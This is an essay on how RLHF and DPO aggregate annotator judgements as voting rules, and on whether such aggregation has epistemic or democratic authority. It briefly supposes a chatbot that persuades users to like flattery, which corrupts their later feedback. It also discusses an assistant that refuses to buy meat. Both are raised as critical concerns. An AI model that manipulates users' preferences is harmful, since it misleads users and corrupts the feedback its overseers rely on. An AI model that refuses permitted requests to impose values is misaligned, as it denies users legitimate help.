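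The question behind involvement, whether an extra supporter can hurt an answer, came from voting theory. But people often call DPO "Borda", and anyone relying on that label would have wrongly concluded that this can't happen in DPO, because it never happens under the standard probabilistic version of Borda's rule. Holliday and colleagues found DPO's failures by working out its exact rule. Their test for order effects in Nash learning came from Bayesian epistemology, so voting theory deserves little credit for that discovery.

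The objection is strongest against the account of pretraining. Anyone who understands cross-entropy already expects a model to match the frequencies in its text, and calling the result a linear pool doesn't change that prediction. The main failure that theories of aggregation add to this is the discursive dilemma, and the evidence that it explains why models contradict themselves is weak. Pooling is still a useful way to describe how much each author counts, but so far it has helped us find few failures that we wouldn't have expected from the loss alone.

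### Who chooses the rule

Developers decide which answers to compare, whom to ask, whether to keep minority labels, which loss to use and how strong to make the penalty. Each decision can change the winner. Keeping only majority labels, for instance, replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's.

This doesn't refute the identities, which describe what happens once the developers have made their choices. Someone also has to choose the rule for an ordinary election, but a developer can see the result before choosing. The five people's votes lead to red under DPO and to blue under Nash learning. If a developer tries both and keeps the model she likes better, she decides between red and blue, and the five people have only determined her two options. A developer who commits to a method in advance has less control. Coyne similarly argues that designers can set up a process and then stay at arm's length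 from it.

Bachmann and colleagues propose bringing other people into these decisions. They identify collective choices throughout development, including whether to build a system for a given purpose, how to choose its data, labels, architecture and training objectives, how to fine-tune and deploy it, and which sources it uses while running. They match many of these choices to problems that voting theorists have studied.

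One such choice is the highest error rate people would accept in a deployed system. Suppose five groups would accept at most 1, 2, 4, 5 and 10 per cent. If the median sets the limit, it is 4 per cent, and the last group can't raise it by asking for 50. Choosing a constitution, a written set of principles for a model, is like electing a committee, so rules for electing several winners apply. Stakeholders could also veto architectures they find unacceptable, such as those that use a great deal of energy, and leave the final choice to engineers.

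Each group could state what mix of sources it wants in the training data. If three groups want news to make up 20, 30 and 70 per cent of the text, the average is 40 per cent. Adopting that figure would make explicit how much weight news gets, which is now implicit in pretraining, but it would not determine how much weight each author gets within a source.

The proposal accepts much of the objection about developers. Bachmann and colleagues exclude the company that controls the system from the list of stakeholders because it chooses the function $f$. They also note that current systems often ignore democratic input or have no way to receive it. So they propose a way to make AI development a collective choice, and don't argue that ordinary training already is one.

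Separate votes at each stage could also produce a combination that nobody wants. Suppose three groups vote on three expensive features, and each group believes the budget covers only two:

| Group | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

Every feature wins by two votes to one, so the groups approve all three and exceed the budget. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that stages of development depend on one another but leave this out of their diagram of the process. They list one case as an open problem: how to choose, in a single vote, both the measures for judging a system and the thresholds it must meet.

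They also leave open who the stakeholders are and how to consult non-experts. Some groups may deserve more weight at a given stage. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic process to set those weights too, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, though someone would still have to choose the council's members.

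## What a vote over human judgements would justify morally

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer an answer saying that eating meat is acceptable, and the other 40 prefer one saying that it is wrong. With a penalty of 0.1 and a reference model that gives the two answers equally often, RLHF produces a model that gives the first answer about 98 per cent of the time. The identities explain how this happens, but they don't establish whether anyone has a reason to accept the result.

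We can read the result in three ways. On the evidential reading, there is a truth about whether eating meat is wrong, each annotator is a fallible judge of it, and training estimates it from their judgements. On the procedural reading, people disagree about values, and counting their preferences is a fair way to decide what the chatbot will say. On the descriptive reading, the result describes how labels become answers but provides no moral justification.

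### Many judges of one truth

The best-known argument for the evidential reading is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer, and each juror independently has the same chance, above one half, of choosing the right one. Then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the (odd) number of jurors grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

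1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) considers three jurors who are each right 60 per cent of the time. The probability that all three or exactly two are right, and so that the majority is right, is $0.6^3+3\times0.6^2\times0.4=0.648$. With 17 such jurors the probability is 80 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent. But if each juror is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

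Independence is a demanding assumption, because people who never talk to each other can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes such as shared evidence, shared concepts and a noisy room. Suppose all the annotators check a claim on the same website, which is misleading on a fifth of questions. Each annotator is right 70 per cent of the time when the website is sound and 20 per cent when it misleads. Each is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority vote of even an enormous panel is now right only 80 per cent of the time. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors and expert panels often share evidence in this way. Annotators who have read the same guidelines and popular websites probably do too.

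Treating the sound and misleading cases separately does not rescue the theorem. The annotators' errors are then independent within each case, but in the misleading case the annotators are worse than a coin toss, so the theorem's competence assumption fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It defends the more modest conclusion that larger groups tend to do better but never become infallible.

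### Two estimates from the same votes

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) extends the evidential reading to more than two options. It starts from a noise model, which gives the probability of each possible vote given the correct outcome. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the outcome that would make the actual votes most probable.

In Condorcet's noise model, each voter orders each pair of options correctly with probability $p>\tfrac12$. If the correct ranking agrees with $a$ of the pairwise votes and disagrees with $d$, the votes have probability $p^a(1-p)^d$, so the best estimate is the ranking with the fewest disagreements. Condorcet solved the problem for up to three options. Two centuries later, Peyton Young solved it for any number and showed that the answer is Kemeny's rule. For the five people and three colours, Kemeny's ranking puts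 blue first and contradicts one fewer pairwise vote than Borda's, which puts red first. At $p=0.6$, the votes are therefore 1.5 times as probable under Kemeny's ranking as under Borda's.

Borda's rule is also a maximum-likelihood estimate, but under a different noise model. In Conitzer and Sandholm's model, a voter puts the truly best option in each position with a probability proportional to 2 raised to the number of points for that position. With three options, voters rank the best one first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. If a given option is best, the probability of all the votes is then proportional to $2^{\text{total points}}$ for that option. Red has 7 points and blue has 6, so the votes are twice as probable if red is best as they are if blue is best.

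The same five ballots are therefore evidence for blue under one theory of human error and for red under another. On the evidential reading, choosing a voting rule means choosing a theory of how people err, and data can count against that theory. For instance, the Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes wrongly predicts that most people prefer red to blue. With only five voters, this error could be due to chance, but with a thousand voting in the same proportions, it could not. The scores would still follow Borda's order, but we could no longer defend them as estimates of a single quality that everyone perceives with Bradley–Terry noise.

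Conitzer and Sandholm also prove that some voting rules are not maximum-likelihood estimates for any noise model in which voters err independently and with the same probabilities. A rule cannot be such an estimate if it can choose the same winner in each of two groups of voters but a different winner when the groups vote together. Copeland's rule, which majority labels produce, can do this when there are five options.

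If votes need not be independent, every voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimate for some noise model, because we can choose a model that gives probability zero to any set of votes for which the rule would give the wrong answer. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a rule maximises the voters' total utility, for some definition of utility, if and only if it is a maximum-likelihood estimate for some noise model. So we can't tell from the formula for counting votes whether the votes are evidence of a truth or claims about what people want.

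### Is there a moral truth to estimate?

Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes the existence of an objectively correct alternative as the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. This is unproblematic when annotators are judging the date of a battle, but when they are judging the ethics of eating meat, it requires a moral truth that doesn't depend on the vote. The argument also requires annotators to be right about that truth more often than not, and nobody has a set of known correct answers to check them against. If each annotator is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of a large panel is almost certainly right, but if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certainly wrong.

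Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that people often favour democratic methods because they doubt that there is one moral truth, or that anyone knows how to find it. If these people then appeal to the jury theorem, they have to assume the truth they doubted. The theorem may not even favour the public. If moral experts exist and are each right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three of them is right 90 per cent of the time, which is more often than a majority vote among 17 members of the public who are each right 60 per cent of the time.

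The evidential reading is more plausible when annotators judge whether an answer meets a stated standard. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that RLHF labels are usually judgements of this kind, because developers ask which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one the annotator would like to receive. A panel's votes can then be good evidence that an answer is harmless as the guidelines define it, but not that the guidelines define harm correctly.

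### Fair rules for people who disagree

If no truth settles the matter, the case for a vote has to rest on fairness. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the replies. They expect this to produce a fairer system that more people accept, as well as more accurate feedback on factual questions. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* makes the related argument that when people disagree because their values differ, it is better to judge a rule by axioms that express consensus and fairness than by how well it estimates a common truth.

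Conitzer and colleagues propose using an explicit voting rule in training. A jury would rank the answers to each prompt, a rule chosen in advance would combine the rankings, and the reward model would learn from the collective ranking. Alternatively, developers could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combine the predicted ratings of a representative population. A chatbot could hold this simulated vote each time someone asks it a question. Both versions let people see and dispute the rule, although a simulated vote represents people only as well as the model predicts their ratings.

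The choice of rule also affects whether people have a reason to be honest. Suppose an evaluator thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If the developers use the average, an honest report produces a 5, but she can bring it down to 4, closer to her own view, by reporting 0. If they use the median, as in the earlier vote on error rates, she would gain nothing by exaggerating.

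Someone still has to defend the axioms behind the vote. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether everyone's feedback should count equally, since some evaluators are more experienced and some merely follow others. Steingrüber and Baum call the general difficulty a bootstrapping problem. A democratic procedure rests on moral assumptions, such as the equality of votes, that some of the people it affects may reasonably reject. Steingrüber and Baum don't consider this objection decisive, and a fair reply is that we can be unsure whether eating meat is wrong and still be fairly sure that people deserve an equal say.

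### A rule nobody announced

Even a fair rule might lack authority if nobody agreed to use it. Researchers connected RLHF with Borda's rule only in 2023, after companies had released models trained with RLHF, so the annotators can hardly have consented to a Borda count. Most people who use the models never had a vote. Conitzer and colleagues describe the aggregation in ordinary RLHF as "rather intransparent or flawed".

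Following a voting rule does not by itself give a result the authority of an election. An opinion poll can put the same question to the same people as an election and count the replies in the same way, but nobody takes office by winning a poll. The winner of an election has authority because people set up the election to decide something and knew this when they voted. Proving that a reward model follows Borda's rule establishes only how the developers counted the labels.

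Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that current methods such as RLHF fail to be democratic. Steingrüber and Baum reply that this misunderstands what RLHF is for. It is a technique for putting norms into a system, and either experts or the public could decide which norms. This is a good defence against the criticism, but it also means that RLHF has no democratic authority of its own. Any authority has to come from how people chose the norms that the labels express.

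A developer may need less justification if people can easily avoid the system. Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its user can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop herself, it coerces her no more than a vegan supermarket does. If it became the standard way to shop, she might have no practical alternative, and its makers would be imposing their values on her. A variety of assistants could therefore reduce the problem without a vote, unless they all refused the same requests.

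A developer who is unsure about ethics also has alternatives to voting. Steingrüber and Baum discuss William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord's rule of choosing the action with the highest expected moral value. Suppose a developer gives a 60 per cent probability to the view that eating meat is fine and worth 1 unit, and 40 per cent to the view that it is a serious wrong worth −10. The expected value of eating meat is $0.6\times1-0.4\times10=-3.4$, so under this rule the developer would decide against it, although a vote weighted by the same probabilities would approve it. But someone has to choose those probabilities and put rival moral theories on one scale, which may be as controversial as the original question.

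The descriptive reading avoids these difficulties because it claims no authority for the result. It is still useful to critics, because someone who knows that a 60 to 40 split became a 98 per cent answer can object to that step, whatever she thinks about meat.

### Decisions that come before any vote

Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that society has no single collective view for an AI system to discover. Designers first have to decide who has standing, how to measure people's views and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the vote, because a vote about who may vote needs an electorate too. American women, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

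Seth Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive. Driving style can change the energy used per mile by 13 per cent, so the choice affects people outside the car as well as its passengers. If the car learns only from its passengers, nobody else has standing in the decision. How their views are measured matters just as much. An environmentalist who drives fast would teach the car one thing by driving it and another by answering a questionnaire, and either could be taken as her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future compared with the present. The annual discount rates ranged from −6 per cent, which makes future benefits worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes future benefits worth nothing.

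He concludes that designers can't use a vote to avoid thinking about ethics. He accepts a weaker version of the fairness argument, in which consulting people reduces how much designers impose their own views. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, agree that combining people's views moves the moral decisions elsewhere, often out of sight. They present their position as opposed to Conitzer and colleagues' position.

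The two sides are closer than this suggests. Conitzer and colleagues treat the choice of participants as an open moral question. They suggest representative samples, citizens' assemblies or elected delegates, and say that others could speak for small children and animals. They don't claim that a vote makes moral judgement unnecessary, which is the view Seth Baum's argument refutes. His argument also doesn't show that a vote is no better than the developer's own opinion. Every country has to set a voting age before it can hold an election, and people can argue about the age without wanting to abolish elections.

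Another problem arises if the system can influence the people who vote on its behaviour. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum considers people who try to change society's values, or even its membership, to change what such an AI system does. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the same worry about the system itself, because people form preferences partly through their interactions with it. If a chatbot gradually persuades its users to like flattery, their later votes for flattering answers will be sincere. A method that measures only whether the chatbot satisfies expressed preferences can't distinguish this persuasion from respecting what users wanted all along.

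### Prejudice and minorities

Annotators can also be prejudiced or ill-informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators don't notice certain forms of discrimination, a system trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest that giving everyone's judgements equal weight may itself be unjust to people who understand the harm better.

The arithmetic of the jury theorem supports their concern. Suppose 92 of 100 annotators recognise a coded insult 40 per cent of the time, while the eight who belong to the group it targets recognise it 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of the hundred will recognise the insult about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for a majority of three annotators from the targeted group.

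Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest choosing annotators from the people most directly affected, or in some disputes giving all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. Both remedies need a justification from outside the vote. Developers have to decide who is affected, and they can't use a majority vote to establish that the majority is less competent.

Some decisions arguably shouldn't go to a vote. Baum and Slavkovik draw on Amartya Sen's liberalism condition, which leaves certain matters to individuals. If someone wants her phone to block nude images because she considers nudity wrong, setting the filter by everyone's average opinion of nudity would violate her autonomy.

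Sen proved in 1970 that even this modest right can conflict with unanimity. Suppose a chatbot has written one explicit story, and either Ann reads it, Ben reads it or nobody does. Ann would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it herself than let Ben read it. Ben would most like Ann to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each may decide whether to read it, the collective ranking must put "nobody" above "Ann", as Ann prefers, and "Ben" above "nobody", as Ben prefers. It therefore puts "Ben" above "Ann", although both would rather Ann read it than Ben. A developer who wants to protect personal choices may therefore have to give up unanimity in some cases, even though it looks like the least controversial axiom.

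### Are preferences the right input?

John Harsanyi made the strongest theoretical case for combining preferences. Suppose that everyone's preferences and the AI system's satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts. If the system must also prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, Harsanyi's theorem implies that its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. Ordinary RLHF doesn't compute such a sum, because pairwise votes contain too little information about how strongly people feel.

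Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the goal itself. They argue that some of a person's values can't be measured on a common scale, and that comparing one person's gains with another's requires a moral judgement that doesn't follow from utility theory. They also think that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to them. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up these replies is a reasonable way to measure enjoyment, but not to decide whether the chatbot should be allowed to write the stories, because the copyright holders might deserve a veto.

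Their alternative is a form of contractualism, the view that rules are justified if the people they affect could reasonably agree to them. Stakeholders would negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays, and developers could still use votes to train systems to meet those standards. We would then judge a voting rule as a tool, by how well it serves the agreed standards in practice.

One objection is that people won't agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome, and that people can use separate systems where their choices do little harm to others. Where there is no agreement, developers could follow the agreement people would have reached. But somebody has to work out what that agreement would be, which again raises Seth Baum's questions about standing and measurement.

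People who disagree about eating meat might well accept an assistant that explains both positions and orders whatever legal food its user requests. But Steingrüber and Baum warn that such agreements may cover too little to guide a system. This agreement would not help an assistant that must plan a single lunch menu for a whole school.
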